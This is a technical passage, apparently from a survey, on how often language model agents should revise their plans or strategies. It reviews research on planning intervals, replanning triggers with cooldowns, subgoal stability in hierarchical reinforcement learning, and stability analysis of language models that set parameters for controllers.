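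The model leaves out abrupt change. A shop's market may stay the same for months and then shift within a day because its rivals have installed pricing agents. On a fixed schedule, the agent makes most of its revisions when nothing has changed, and it responds to the shift about half an interval late on average.

The formula also leaves out revisions that make things worse. A language model can misread the situation and discard a good policy, or alternate between two reasonable policies and give neither enough time to work. Any average damage per revision adds to $c$ and makes the best interval longer. An agent with an unreliable strategy layer should therefore revise less often. If its new strategies are usually worse than the one in force, it shouldn't revise at all, and the formula no longer applies.

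### Planning every few steps

A similar trade-off appears in the work of Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, who also measured it. They define the planning advantage as the improvement the agent can expect from replacing its current plan:

$$A_{\text{plan}} = \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_t, z_{\text{new}}) - V(s_t, z_{t-1})\big]$$

$V$ is the expected future reward under a given plan, and the average is over the new plans that the model might write. HiPER makes almost the same comparison when it scores a decision to switch. The agent should write a new plan only when the advantage is greater than the cost:

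$$C_{\text{plan}} = C_{\text{tokens}} + C_{\text{latency}} + C_{\text{noise}}$$

The token cost is proportional to the length of the plan. The latency cost comes from the time the agent spends planning, and it is zero in the turn-based games that Paglieri and colleagues used, because those games do not advance while the agent plans. The last cost, instability, is the harm from erratic changes of plan, which they write as $k f (1 - \bar{Q})$, where $f$ is how often the agent plans, $\bar{Q}$ is the average quality of its plans and $k$ is a constant. Frequent planning therefore does the most harm when the plans are poor. These quantities describe what good timing would have to achieve, and the agent never computes them.

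Paglieri and colleagues call the gradual loss of a plan's usefulness "plan drift", which corresponds to $d$ in the model above. An abstract plan, such as controlling the centre in chess, drifts slowly but gives little guidance about the next move. A list of specific moves gives clear guidance but can become useless after one unexpected reply.

One experiment tested the effect of the planning interval on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with no further training, by varying only how often the prompt asked for a plan. Some agents never planned, some planned before every action, and others planned every 2, 4, 8 or more steps. Each version played 100 games of Crafter, a survival game modelled on Minecraft in which players gather resources, make tools and fight monsters.

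The agent that planned every four steps earned the highest average reward, 0.379, but its lead was small. The agent that never planned earned 0.343. The one that always planned wrote about 70 times as many tokens as the one that never planned, but earned only 0.349.

A second game helps explain why constant planning does badly. The agent has to move through a graph to a target node but can observe only nearby connections. Paglieri and colleagues counted how often it returned to the node it had occupied two steps earlier. The agent that planned before every action did this most and reached the target less often than agents that planned at longer intervals. Agents that never planned also went back and forth a lot. This fits the idea that keeping a plan makes behaviour consistent and that constant replanning undoes the benefit. But constant planning also fills the context with text, which can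 distract a model from the relevant parts, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

Paglieri and colleagues describe the pattern as a "Goldilocks" zone and report that it holds across models and games, but their results for other models look more mixed. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model did sharply worse the more it planned, in Crafter and in a set of text adventures. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the graph when it never planned or planned roughly once, at the start. Constant planning clearly hurt Gemini in Crafter, partly because the model confused the marker for a plan with the markers it normally uses for its own reasoning.

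These exceptions can fit the simple model. The small Llama model probably writes poor plans, so each revision hurts its performance, and the graph may be so easy for Gemini that a new plan doesn't help. Still, the exceptions show that a designer can't assume the best interval for one model or task will suit another.

### Why one agent did best with a new plan at every step

In *PilotRL*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found no such zone. Their agent, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, follows instructions in BabyAI, a grid world with rooms, doors and keys. They tested the trained agent with three intervals.

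| New plan | Success | Average steps per task |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 68.24% | 15.8 |
| Every 2 steps | 62.57% | 18.2 |
| Every 5 steps | 53.28% | 24.5 |

The content of the plans is probably part of the explanation. A PilotRL plan is a numbered list that recommends an action for each coming step. If the agent finds a door locked, every later item may be wrong. Such a plan is close to the script of 168 prices that the shop's agent could write on Sunday night, and it goes stale very quickly. Paglieri and colleagues asked their untrained agents for a high-level plan, which one surprising observation is less likely to overturn.

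Training made the PilotRL agent more dependent on its plan. In the first of three training stages, a separate language model gave each action 2 points if it fully complied with the current step of the plan, 1 if it partly complied and 0 if it didn't. An agent trained this way will also tend to follow an outdated plan. The untrained Llama model had not been rewarded for compliance and could more easily depart from a plan that no longer made sense.

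PilotRL also limits instability when it revises its plan. It keeps the steps it has already carried out and edits the rest, so consecutive plans are likely to resemble each other.

The agent was trained with a new plan at every step but tested with new plans every two or five steps, so some of the drop in success may reflect unfamiliar conditions. Lu and colleagues didn't train separate agents for the longer intervals, which would have settled this. The success rates also rely on a language model's judgments, although these agreed with human experts in about 98% of a sample.

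PilotRL performs best with $K = 1$, which makes it a flat agent by the definition used here, even though it writes a plan. The contrast with Crafter suggests that a long interval between revisions helps only when the strategy is abstract enough to stay valid over several observations. This is an inference that neither experiment tested, and the two also differ in training, environment and model size.

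### Triggers, and limits on triggers

A trigger should be most useful when change is abrupt. To extend the illustration, suppose conditions change once every 100 steps on average, and after each change the old strategy loses 50 per step until the agent revises it. Each revision still adds a loss of 9. The best fixed schedule is again to revise about every 6 steps, with a mean loss of about 2.7 per step.

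A trigger that responds after one bad step loses $(9 + 50)/100$, or about 0.6 per step. One that responds after five loses $(9 + 250)/100$, or about 2.6 per step, which is hardly better than the schedule. Each false alarm adds another 9 to the total loss. A trigger's value therefore depends heavily on how quickly and reliably it detects the change.

Triggers can also fire too often. A robot that replans after every failed action may abandon each new plan before it has had time to work. BRACE, which Liu, You and colleagues (2026), in *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck*, designed for robots and other embodied agents with a language model as planner, puts a gate between the trigger and the planner. Signals can come from a timer, from failures (such as repeated failed actions or a departure from the expected path) or from hazards (such as a warning about a conflict with another robot). The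 program then computes

$$u_t = \mathbf{1}\big[\tau_t \wedge (\Delta_t \ge \delta) \wedge (\kappa_t \ge \omega)\big]$$

and calls the planner only if $u_t = 1$. The symbol $\wedge$ means "and", and $\tau_t$ is true if there is a signal. $\Delta_t$ is the number of steps since the last call to the planner, which must be at least the cooldown $\delta$. $\kappa_t$ is the number of steps since the plan last changed, which must be at least the commit window $\omega$.

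In the shop, the cooldown might be 6 hours and the commit window 24. Suppose the agent adopts a new pricing policy at 9 a.m., and a rival's price cut triggers a signal at 7 p.m. The cooldown is over, but the policy is only ten hours old, so the executor keeps following it. The two limits differ because a call to the planner doesn't always change the plan. The cooldown limits how often the agent calls the planner, while the commit window sets a dwell time, the minimum time the agent keeps a strategy. BRACE can relax both limits if failures persist, so a clearly broken plan need not stay in place for the full 24 hours.

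When the gate opens, BRACE also limits the number of tokens the planner can read and sets a deadline for its answer. The planner's prompt accumulates the history of the episode and messages from other robots, so later calls tend to take longer. Slow calls delay execution, which can cause the next trigger. To stay within these limits, a component called E-RECAP removes the parts of the prompt that it predicts matter least, but always keeps some text from the beginning and the end.

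In simulations where agents already completed every task without BRACE, adding BRACE with E-RECAP cut the tokens per call by 62–92%. The share of calls that missed their deadline fell from 85.5–100% to 4.7–50%. In a harder simulation of robots handling objects, agents without BRACE failed whether they replanned or kept their original plan, while agents using BRACE with E-RECAP completed 80% of the tasks. The shorter prompts probably explain much of the improvement in meeting deadlines. These results are therefore good evidence for giving each revision a budget, but they don't show how much the cooldown and the commit window contribute.

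BRACE can respond to an action that fails outright. Agents in text games often fail less obviously: they keep trying small variations on an approach that can't work, and eventually run out of steps. *Within-Episode Failure Recovery in LLM Agents via Progress-Gated Dual-Process Routing*, by Kadu and Krishnan, uses lack of progress as the trigger for revision. Their system, *ReflexGrad* (2025), keeps a policy in plain language and revises it in two ways.

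Every three steps, a fast process has a language model criticise the policy in light of recent actions and adjust it. An evaluator scores the agent's progress at each step, and five low scores in a row start a slow process. In this process, the language model identifies which actions failed, diagnoses the cause and writes a recovery plan. The program then suspends the fast process for five steps so that routine adjustments can't interfere with the new plan before the agent has tried it.

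The system therefore combines a schedule for small corrections, a trigger for large ones and a short dwell time. On 134 ALFWorld household tasks, with ten runs and no worked examples in the prompt, it raised the success rate of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 35.1% to 75.4%. With GPT-5 the rate rose from 46.3% to 88.1%.

Much of this gain seems to come from extra computation rather than from the timing of revisions. When Kadu and Krishnan compared their system with other methods that used the same amount of computation, its margins were far smaller than 40 points. It beat a method that searches over possible sequences of actions by 2.7 percentage points, one that explores several lines of reasoning by 5.7 and one that has the model criticise its own output by 6.7. A comparison with the same slow process on a fixed schedule would show more directly what the trigger adds.

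Waiting for five low scores keeps the agent from overreacting to one bad step, but it also delays every revision. This kind of trigger also can't detect when a strategy is making steady progress but a better one is available. The shop could sell kettles every hour at £23 and never trigger a revision, even if customers would now pay £30.

### Learning when to plan

A designer can let the model decide when to revise its strategy instead of specifying triggers. Paglieri and colleagues first tried this with instructions such as to plan only when necessary. This didn't work reliably, because the models often planned at every step or not at all.

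They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in two stages. It first imitated 1,024 Crafter games played by the 70-billion-parameter model, which had planned every 2 to 12 steps. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, it chose at each step whether to write a new plan before acting. A comparison model imitated the same actions with the plans removed, then received the same kind of reinforcement learning. The table gives the average reward in Crafter.

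| Training | Never plans | Decides when to plan |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.274 | 0.210 |
| Imitation only | 0.286 | 0.343 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 0.298 | 0.387 |

Reinforcement learning alone didn't teach the model to plan well, and having the option to plan made the model perform worse. After imitation, the option helped, and reinforcement learning then increased the benefit. The final agent slightly outscored the untrained 70-billion-parameter model at that model's best interval (0.387 against 0.379) and wrote 85% fewer tokens. Only the final agent had trained on the game, so it is fairer to compare it with the agent that never plans, which scored 0.298. The planning agent wrote about twice as many tokens as that agent, so some of its lead could come from having more text to reason in.

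The agent's timing remained imperfect. Paglieri and colleagues had another language model judge whether the agent had carried out each plan and whether it had a good reason for each new one, such as the appearance of a monster. The agent completed 20% of its plans within 15 steps and replaced another 41% for good reason. After imitation alone, the figures were 16% and 35%. The remaining plans, about two in five, were neither completed within 15 steps nor replaced for good reason, although the agent may have completed some of them later.

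The plans also seem to matter less once the agent is well trained. When Paglieri and colleagues penalized it for every planning token, it planned less often and more briefly, but its score hardly changed. They suggest that the agent had absorbed much of the planning into its weights. If so, writing plans may help the agent more during training than afterwards.

Agents that learn when to plan can also learn to stop planning. In early experiments, penalties for frequent planning and other unwanted behaviour often led agents to stop altogether. In a later test, when training did too little to keep the model close to its starting point, the agent tended to write one plan at the beginning of the game and never revise it.

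### Subgoals that change too early or too late

HiPER can have the opposite problem and switch subgoals too often. Its score for a decision to keep or switch does not directly account for how long the current subgoal has been in place, so it does not specifically discourage the model from writing a new subgoal every turn.

Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, trained HiPER on a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and measured two kinds of error. A premature SWITCH replaces a subgoal that has been in force for only one turn, and a stale KEEP retains one that has been in force for eight turns or more. By the end of training, HiPER made a premature SWITCH on 55.3% of turns in ALFWorld and 59.7% in WebShop. Stale KEEPs made up 14.7% and 11.0%, respectively. The average ALFWorld subgoal lasted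 only 1.7 turns.

Their method, STAC, adds a penalty for each error. Let $\bar{A}_t$ be HiPER's advantage for the decision to keep or switch, rescaled so that the decisions in each training batch have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let $n_t$ be the number of turns for which the current subgoal has been in force. STAC replaces $\bar{A}_t$ with

$$\bar{A}_t - 0.1 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{SWITCH and } n_t < 2] - 0.1 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{KEEP and } n_t \ge 8]$$

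The penalty is a tenth of a standard deviation, so it matters only for close decisions. If the agent replaces a one-turn subgoal and the decision has an advantage of 0.05, the penalty reduces this to −0.05, and training makes such a switch less likely. An advantage of 0.8 falls only to 0.7, and training still makes the switch more likely, so the agent can change its subgoal immediately when there is a strong reason.

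STAC's penalties apply only to the words KEEP and SWITCH, and they leave the reward, the critic's targets and the scores for subgoals and actions unchanged. HiPER's own penalty for KEEP is part of the reward, so it also affects what the critic learns and, through the critic, how training scores other decisions.

Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues chose the two thresholds by reasoning and didn't test alternatives. They based the lower threshold on the fact that an agent is effectively flat if every subgoal lasts one turn. For the upper threshold, they divided the 50-turn episode limit by the average number of phases in solved tasks. This gave 8.9 turns for ALFWorld and 10.8 for WebShop, and they used 8 for both.

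The next table gives success rates from the best point in training, averaged over three runs. GiGPO is again the strongest flat method.

| Model and task | GiGPO | HiPER | STAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.6B, ALFWorld | 59.1% | 83.3% | 91.4% |
| Qwen 0.6B, WebShop | 51.3% | 61.4% | 69.3% |
| Llama 1B, ALFWorld | 12.5% | 28.6% | 52.1% |
| Llama 1B, WebShop | 1.6% | 1.8% | 17.6% |

To separate the two penalties, Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues also trained the Qwen model with only one of them. In ALFWorld, they obtained these results:

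| Penalty | Success | Premature SWITCH, share of turns | Stale KEEP, share of turns | Mean turns per subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (HiPER) | 83.3% | 55.3% | 14.7% | 1.7 |
| On premature SWITCH | 89.2% | 8.5% | 18.5% | 4.7 |
| On stale KEEP | 84.1% | 56.5% | 4.5% | 1.6 |
| On both (STAC) | 91.4% | 7.3% | 9.8% | 4.0 |

Each penalty reduces the error it targets and doesn't clearly reduce the other. Most of the gain in success seems to come from preventing premature switches. However, three runs per version are too few to establish how the versions rank. Even the main ALFWorld result, a gain of 8.1 points over HiPER, has a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 16.0.

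Almost all of STAC's gain over HiPER on ALFWorld with the Qwen model comes from tasks in which the agent must find and place two objects. HiPER completed 23.1% of these, with very large differences between runs, and STAC completed 81.1%. On the other five task types, the two methods were within about three percentage points of each other. We would expect this if persistence matters, because the agent must finish with one object before turning to the next. It also means that simple household tasks gain little from steadier subgoals.

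Without STAC, HiPER's subgoals lasted 1.7 turns, which makes the agent nearly flat, yet it still beat GiGPO by 24 points in ALFWorld. With a model this small, much of HiPER's lead therefore probably comes from its reply format or its way of scoring decisions, and less from holding a strategy over time.

The comparison also uses a modified HiPER, because Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues switched off HiPER's KEEP penalty in both methods to isolate the effect of their own penalties. Peng and colleagues had added the KEEP penalty to discourage the opposite error, holding a subgoal too long. The same method can therefore evidently err in either direction, depending on the model or the details of training, which is a reason to penalise both errors. But Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues acknowledge that a well-tuned KEEP penalty, or a simple rule against switching after one turn, might have achieved the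 same gain. Such a rule would act like BRACE's commit window and would need no extra term in training.

Success in ALFWorld also depended on the size of the penalty. It peaked at 91.4% with a penalty of 0.1 and fell to 87.5% at 0.4, although the stronger penalty made both errors rarer. Some early switches and long-held subgoals are evidently correct, so an agent shouldn't try to eliminate them. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues chose 0.1 because it did best in this comparison, which makes the ALFWorld figure slightly optimistic, but they used the same value for WebShop and for the Llama model.

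The two main models have only 0.6 and 1 billion parameters. In a check with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the gain in ALFWorld was smaller, at 3.9 points. Peng and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter version of HiPER, with its KEEP penalty on, already completed nearly all two-object tasks, leaving little for STAC to correct. Unstable subgoals may therefore be mainly a problem of very small models, at least on tasks this short.

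## What slow revision does for stability

"Stable" has three meanings in this field, and slow strategy revision affects each differently. Designers often expect an agent that revises its strategy slowly to be more stable. STAC's results fit that expectation, since its small models did better once their subgoals lasted longer.

### Three meanings of stability

To a control engineer, a system is stable if it stays within bounds. After a shock, the shop's stock and cash return to near their targets instead of moving further away. Behaviour is stable if the agent does similar things in similar situations and doesn't keep reversing itself. Training is stable if performance settles at a good level as the agent learns, and does so on every run.

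An agent can have one kind of stability without the others. AllPath, the trading agent, behaved consistently on the days its loss limits were not operating, but nothing kept its losses within bounds. A shop agent that follows a rival's volatile price every hour behaves erratically, yet it may keep stock close to its target. Training can converge on a policy that moves an agent back and forth between two places forever.

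Slow revision guarantees only that the policy stays the same between revisions. If $K$ is 168 hours, the pricing policy can't change more than once a week. Prices can still swing within the week because the executor responds to the state, and next week's policy can reverse this week's. A language model may write different policies in two identical weeks, because its output is usually partly random.

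The claim that slow revision keeps a system within bounds is stronger, and it rests on four premises:

- The executor needs time to settle under a strategy, and holding the strategy provides that time.
- Every strategy is safe to follow for as long as the agent holds it.
- A revision can be wrong only by a limited amount.
- The world changes little between revisions.

If any of these is false, a longer interval can make the agent less stable. The calculations below, which test them, are illustrations with invented numbers.

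### Time to settle

Let $x$ and $y$ be the distances of the shop's stock and cash from their targets. Strategy 1 turns $(x, y)$ into $(2y, 0)$ at each step. It trades kettles to remove the cash error, but this leaves a stock error twice as large. Strategy 2 turns $(x, y)$ into $(0, 2x)$, so it removes the stock error and leaves a cash error twice as large.

Either strategy works if the agent holds it for two steps. Under strategy 1, the errors go from $(x, y)$ to $(2y, 0)$ and then to $(0, 0)$. Strategy 2 also brings every starting point to zero in two steps. But if the agent starts at $(0, 1)$ and alternates, beginning with strategy 1, the errors run

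$$(0,1) \to (2,0) \to (0,4) \to (8,0) \to (0,16)$$

They grow fourfold every two steps and reach 1,024 after ten. Both strategies are safe on their own, so the growth comes entirely from the switching.

A sensible-looking trigger can produce this pattern. Suppose the agent always picks the strategy that removes the larger error. It picks strategy 1 at $(0, 1)$, strategy 2 at $(2, 0)$, and so on, and the shop's errors still grow without limit. Choosing by coin toss would be much safer, because using the same strategy twice in a row clears both errors. After ten tosses, the chance that any error remains is 1 in 1,024. The danger here therefore comes from switches that follow the state too closely, not from frequent switching in itself.

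A dwell time of two steps solves the problem completely. Most strategies don't bring errors to exactly zero, but a similar calculation applies. Suppose that under any strategy, the error after $k$ steps is at most $C\lambda^k$ times what it was at the start, where $C$ is at least 1 and allows for an initial setback, and $\lambda$ is below 1. Errors are sure to shrink from one revision to the next if $C\lambda^K < 1$, which means

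$$K > \frac{\ln C}{\ln(1/\lambda)}$$

With $C = 3$ and $\lambda = 0.8$, the agent must hold each strategy for at least five steps.

This assumes all strategies aim at the same target. If each revision also moves the target by up to $b$, the error can grow by as much as $b$ at each revision, and the error just before the next revision eventually stays below $bC\lambda^K/(1 - C\lambda^K)$.

| Steps held | Error after one interval, worst case | Long-run limit before each revision, if $b = 1$ |
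|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.23 times the start | none |
| 6 | 0.79 times | 3.7 |
| 8 | 0.50 times | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.32 times | 0.5 |

There is therefore a case for holding each strategy comfortably longer than the minimum interval. The condition is cautious because it is based on the worst case at every revision, so some agents will stay within bounds with shorter intervals. However, $C$ and $\lambda$ are difficult to find. An engineer can measure how a steam valve responds, but for a language model agent, both numbers depend on every strategy the model might write.

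### Strategies that are unsafe to hold

A dwell time makes things worse when the strategy itself increases the error, because it delays the correction. Suppose the shop raises prices whenever revenue falls below target, which drives away customers and lowers revenue further, so that the error grows by a factor of 1.5 at every step. If the agent replaces this policy after two steps, the error is 2.25 times its starting value. If it holds the policy for ten, the error is about 58 times as large as at the start.

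The agent may not be able to tell early on whether its strategy will recover. A strategy with $C = 3$ and $\lambda = 0.8$ will recover, but it can leave the error at 1.9 times its starting value after two steps, which is close to the 2.25 times of a strategy that never will. The agent is right to wait in the first case, but waiting does harm if the strategy will never recover.

One remedy is to let the agent end the dwell time early if the error passes a hard limit. A limit of four times the starting error would never interrupt the strategy with $C = 3$, and it would stop the bad one after four steps. BRACE's rule of relaxing its limits after persistent failures has a similar purpose. But to set the limit correctly, a designer needs some idea of how large a normal setback is.

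### Mistakes that last

Slow revision gives a language model fewer chances to make a mistake, but each mistake lasts longer. If 1% of the policies the model writes are bad, the agent spends about 1% of its time under a bad policy whether it revises hourly or weekly. With hourly revision that time is scattered in single hours, while with weekly revision it comes as a whole week roughly every two years. When damage compounds, scattered mistakes usually do less harm than one long one.

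Frequent revision also limits the damage from bad policies when their errors can cancel. Suppose each policy is equally likely to gain or lose a shop £1 an hour for as long as it is in use. Over a week, the typical gain or loss is about $\sqrt{168}$, or £13, for a flat agent that sets a new policy every hour, and £168 for an agent that keeps one policy throughout. The flat agent loses this advantage if the model makes the same mistake every time, because the errors then add up.

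A long interval between revisions can give an agent time to run checks like AllPath's, which limit how wrong a revision can be. Without such checks, revising slowly does not limit the error.

The interval between strategy revisions must be longer than the time the executor takes to settle and shorter than the time it takes for changing conditions to make the strategy outdated. If settling takes five steps and changing conditions make each strategy outdated after three, no interval meets both limits.

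### A formal version of the argument

*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys systems in which a language model influences machines, communication networks or teams of robots. It examines when the model can do so without invalidating the guarantees engineers have for the underlying controllers.

In their model, the language model never controls the machine directly. At times $t_k$ it produces a set of parameters $\theta(t_k)$, such as a target, a limit or a choice of operating mode. In simplified form, an ordinary controller $\kappa$ then computes the input $u$ from the machine's state $x$:

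$$u(t) = \kappa\big(x(t); \theta(t_k)\big) \quad \text{until } t_{k+1}$$

Here $\theta$ is the strategy and $\kappa$ is the executor. The gap between revisions must be at least as long as the model takes to answer. This minimum is not a useful dwell time, because it is unrelated to how long the machine needs to settle, and a faster model would shorten it.

Du and Chan then match each weakness of a language model with a problem that control engineers already know. Slow answers act as a delay, since the strategy rests on old data. A failed call acts like a lost message, and the controller keeps the previous parameters. Numbers written as text act like rounded measurements. A hallucination, meaning a confident but false output, acts as a disturbance $\delta$ added to the ideal parameters $\theta^*$:

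$$\theta(t_k) = \theta^*(t_k) + \delta(t_k)$$

If the controller responds smoothly to its parameters, a small $\delta$ can cause only a small error in its actions. The shop's minimum price for a £20 kettle rises by 20p for each percentage point of margin. If the model writes 17% where 15% would be ideal, the minimum price is 40p too high.

The remaining ingredient is input-to-state stability. A system has this property if the effect of its starting point fades and the deviation that remains depends on the size of the disturbances. In symbols,

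$$\|x(t)\| \le h(\|x(0)\|, t) + g\big(\sup_{s \le t}\|d(s)\|\big)$$

where $d$ is the disturbance, $h$ shrinks to zero over time and $g$ grows with the largest disturbance so far. For example, suppose an error shrinks by 20% at every step but a disturbance adds up to 1. Whatever its starting value, the error ends up at no more than about $1/(1 - 0.8) = 5$. A system that multiplies its error by 1.5 has no such limit, however small the disturbances are.

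Du and Chan conclude that if the controller with ideal parameters is input-to-state stable and the language model's error is bounded, the whole system stays within a certain range. The range widens as the model's error or the time between revisions grows. In this account, the stability comes from the controller, and the language model revises slowly because it can't respond faster, rather than because slow revision steadies the agent.

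Du and Chan call their result "a design template, not a theorem", and a proof would need several things that nobody has yet supplied, most importantly a bound on $\delta$. Language models can assign high probability to wrong answers, so their output probabilities don't measure how often they err. Conformal prediction may help, because it uses past cases to build a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. But its standard form assumes that new cases resemble old ones, which is doubtful in a changing environment. Du and Chan report that no current method gives the uniform bound that the template requires.

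A proof would also need the controller to respond smoothly to changes in strategy, and many strategies rule that out. For example, matching rivals and clearing the stock are different modes, with no small step between them. Numerical settings can also fail to meet this requirement. In AllPath, a limit written as "12" instead of 0.12 had no effect.

Finally, a proof would have to cover switching between strategies. Du and Chan note that the stability of systems in which a language model triggers changes of mode remains largely unanalysed. In the stock-and-cash example, each strategy is input-to-state stable on its own and contains no hallucination, but the errors still explode when the agent alternates between them. The theory therefore needs a condition on the whole sequence of strategies, such as a dwell time (a minimum time between switches).

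A trigger doesn't automatically guarantee a minimum gap between revisions. Du and Chan describe a rule that calls the model again when the state has moved by a fixed fraction of its current size since the last call. With a fraction of 0.2, a shop whose stock was 100 kettles above target at the last call revises when the excess falls to about 83 or rises to 125. If the excess was only one kettle, a single sale triggers a revision. Without a minimum gap, the agent would therefore revise most readily when it had almost reached its target.

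Because the bound on $\delta$ is missing, engineers rely on safety filters. A filter changes a command as little as possible to keep the system inside a safe region, for example by blocking any price below cost. It can limit the harm even if the strategy is badly wrong. But a flat agent can have the same filter, so the protection isn't a benefit of slow revision.

The survey supports its claim that slower use of language models goes with stronger guarantees mainly by comparing existing systems. LLM4PLC generates code for industrial controllers before they run, and verification tools can prove properties of that code. SayCan selects a robot's next skill every few seconds and checks whether the skill is feasible. RT-2 produces the robot's movements directly, several times faster, with essentially no formal guarantee. The pattern is plausible, but LLM4PLC's guarantee depends on tools that can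 check its code before use, so slow revision without such a check would not provide the same guarantee.

### Conflicts between layers

Different speeds can also cause instability. Jardine (2026) argues in *CTHA* that a single-loop agent is predictable because it updates at a consistent frequency, and that layers running at different speeds contradict each other and amplify each other's errors. The paper credits the claim about frequency partly to ReAct, which is an odd source because ReAct let the model choose when to think on long tasks.

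Jardine's agent has four layers. The fastest acts at every step, the next runs every three steps, the third revises plans when the agent completes a goal, and the slowest changes general rules between sessions. In one example, a planning layer and the layer below it output conflicting proposals about which file of a program to edit first. The fastest layer attempts both, and the task fails.

CTHA reduces contradictions between layers by giving their messages a fixed format, restricting what each layer may decide, and adding an arbiter that settles conflicts. Layers contradicted each other at 23.7% of decision points without these constraints and at 3.2% with them.

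The main experiments never vary the frequencies while keeping everything else the same, so these numbers don't show that different frequencies cause instability. The cost figures also leave it unclear whether the unconstrained version called all four layers at every step. Jardine wrongly describes the 11.2 points lost by removing all three constraints as larger than the sum of the losses from removing them one at a time, which were 4.0, 6.8 and 5.1 points, a total of 15.9. The evidence is weak because it comes from a single author and has not been independently replicated.

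Jardine describes a real problem, in which a slower layer chooses one option after the layer below has committed resources to another. With two levels, this happens when a revision arrives while the executor is partway through a multi-step job. The designer has to decide whether the executor finishes the job, undoes it or drops it. A longer revision interval makes the problem rarer but does not eliminate it.

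### When both levels learn at once

During training, the strategy layer's problem is non-stationary even if the environment stays the same. The layer learns from records of the form "in state $s$, subgoal $z$ led to state $s'$ and a certain reward". Where a subgoal leads depends on the executor that pursues it, so the probability $p(s' \mid s, z)$ changes as the executor learns. A good subgoal may have failed in an old record only because the executor could not yet pursue it well.

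Researchers in robotics worked on this problem before language model agents existed. *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes HIRO, a system tested on a simulated four-legged robot called the "ant". After a fixed number of steps, HIRO's strategy layer sets a new goal for how the position of the robot's body and limbs should change. The executor earns more reward the closer the robot gets to that goal.

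HIRO corrects old records before it learns from them. Suppose the strategy layer once asked for five metres east and the untrained executor stumbled one metre north. HIRO looks for the goal $\tilde z$ that would make today's executor $\mu$ take the same actions $a_i$ in the same states $s_i$, by minimising

$$\sum_i \|a_i - \mu(s_i, \tilde z_i)\|^2$$

where $\tilde z_i$ is the part of the goal that remains at step $i$. It compares ten candidates: the original goal, the movement that actually occurred and eight random variations on that movement. If "one metre north" fits best, the record now states that the strategy layer asked for one metre north and got it.

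The correction helped most on the hardest tasks, where the ant had to push a block out of its way or into a gap to use as a bridge. On easier tasks, HIRO often did quite well without it. Nachum and colleagues also tried training the executor first and then freezing it. This removes the non-stationarity, so the strategy layer has a steady problem to learn from, but the executor stops improving. Freezing worked better than HIRO on a simple apple-gathering task but worse on the harder navigation tasks, where the ant needed new movements as it reached new places.

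*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) introduces a more radical method, HAC, which trains each level as if the levels below it were already perfect. If the strategy layer sets state A as a target and the robot ends up in state B, the training record is changed to list B as the target. The reward is −1 unless the robot has reached its final goal, so it depends on where the robot ends up and not on the route. The executor's mistakes and random exploratory movements therefore can't distort what the strategy layer learns. Levy and colleagues report that agents with three levels outperformed those with two, which outperformed flat agents, and that HAC outperformed HIRO on three simulated robot tasks.

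This problem depends on how fast each level learns. Holding a goal for several steps doesn't solve it, because the executor can still change between one use of a goal and the next. Multi² avoids the problem because only its executor keeps learning through play. When both levels used reinforcement learning, its results were erratic. Each level may have disturbed the other, though Park and Kwon's experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

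### Freezing or blending

A language model can also destabilise training by revising what the agent should learn. In *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues (2026) trained a team of small networks and had a small Qwen model turn an operator's instructions, such as to avoid collisions, into five weights. Each weight sets the importance of one feature of the team's state, such as its speed or how well it covers the area. The weighted sum $\Phi(s)$ scores each state, and the team receives a bonus of $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ for moving from $s$ to $s'$.

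These weights are not a strategy as defined here, because the networks never receive them as input. When Keddouri and colleagues gave ten different instructions to a trained team that was no longer learning, its success rate was 85% every time. The study is therefore evidence only about the stability of training.

With fixed weights, the bonuses nearly cancel over an episode, because each state's score is added on arrival and subtracted on departure. They can speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. But the networks learn from a store of 5,000 past episodes, so if the weights change after each episode, they learn from conflicting bonuses for the same move.

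Keddouri and colleagues compared three ways of updating the weights. The first adopts the language model's new answer after every episode. Freezing holds the weights fixed through long phases of training. Blending moves them a fifth of the way towards the new answer each time:

$$w_t = 0.2\, w_{\text{new}} + 0.8\, w_{t-1}$$

If the model raises a weight from 1 to 5 and keeps it there, the blended weight is 1.8 after one episode, 2.4 after two and 3.7 after five. The table gives average success over five training runs.

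| Task | No bonus | New weights every episode | Freezing | Blending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents cover three landmarks | 74.4% | 15.2% | 84.1% | 86.7% |
| Agents gather food that needs joint effort | 0.1% | 95.0% | 94.4% | 95.9% |
| Three soldiers fight three others | 98.8% | 96.4% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

On the landmark task, constant revision was far worse than using no language model. On the foraging task, it did no visible harm, probably because the team learned almost nothing without a bonus, and even an inconsistent one gave it a place to start. Keddouri and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation is only a hypothesis, because they tested only one task of each kind.

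Freezing and blending did about equally well, and the difference between them on the landmark task isn't statistically significant ($p = 0.32$). Yet blending changes the weights after every episode. This suggests that training can stay stable without long intervals between revisions if each revision is small. Blending also smooths out random variation in the model's answers. If those variations are independent, the formula reduces their typical size to a third.

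The result is fragile, however. Keddouri and colleagues chose the blending factor of 0.2 after running each option only once. Final success was 42% with a factor of 0.1, 86% with 0.2 and 57.5% with 0.3, and such jumps suggest that chance played a large part. They also didn't test setting new weights every few thousand episodes without blending, which would show how much infrequent revision achieves on its own. With a different learning algorithm, constant revision lowered success on the landmark task only from 80.0% to 75.2%, well within the variation between runs.

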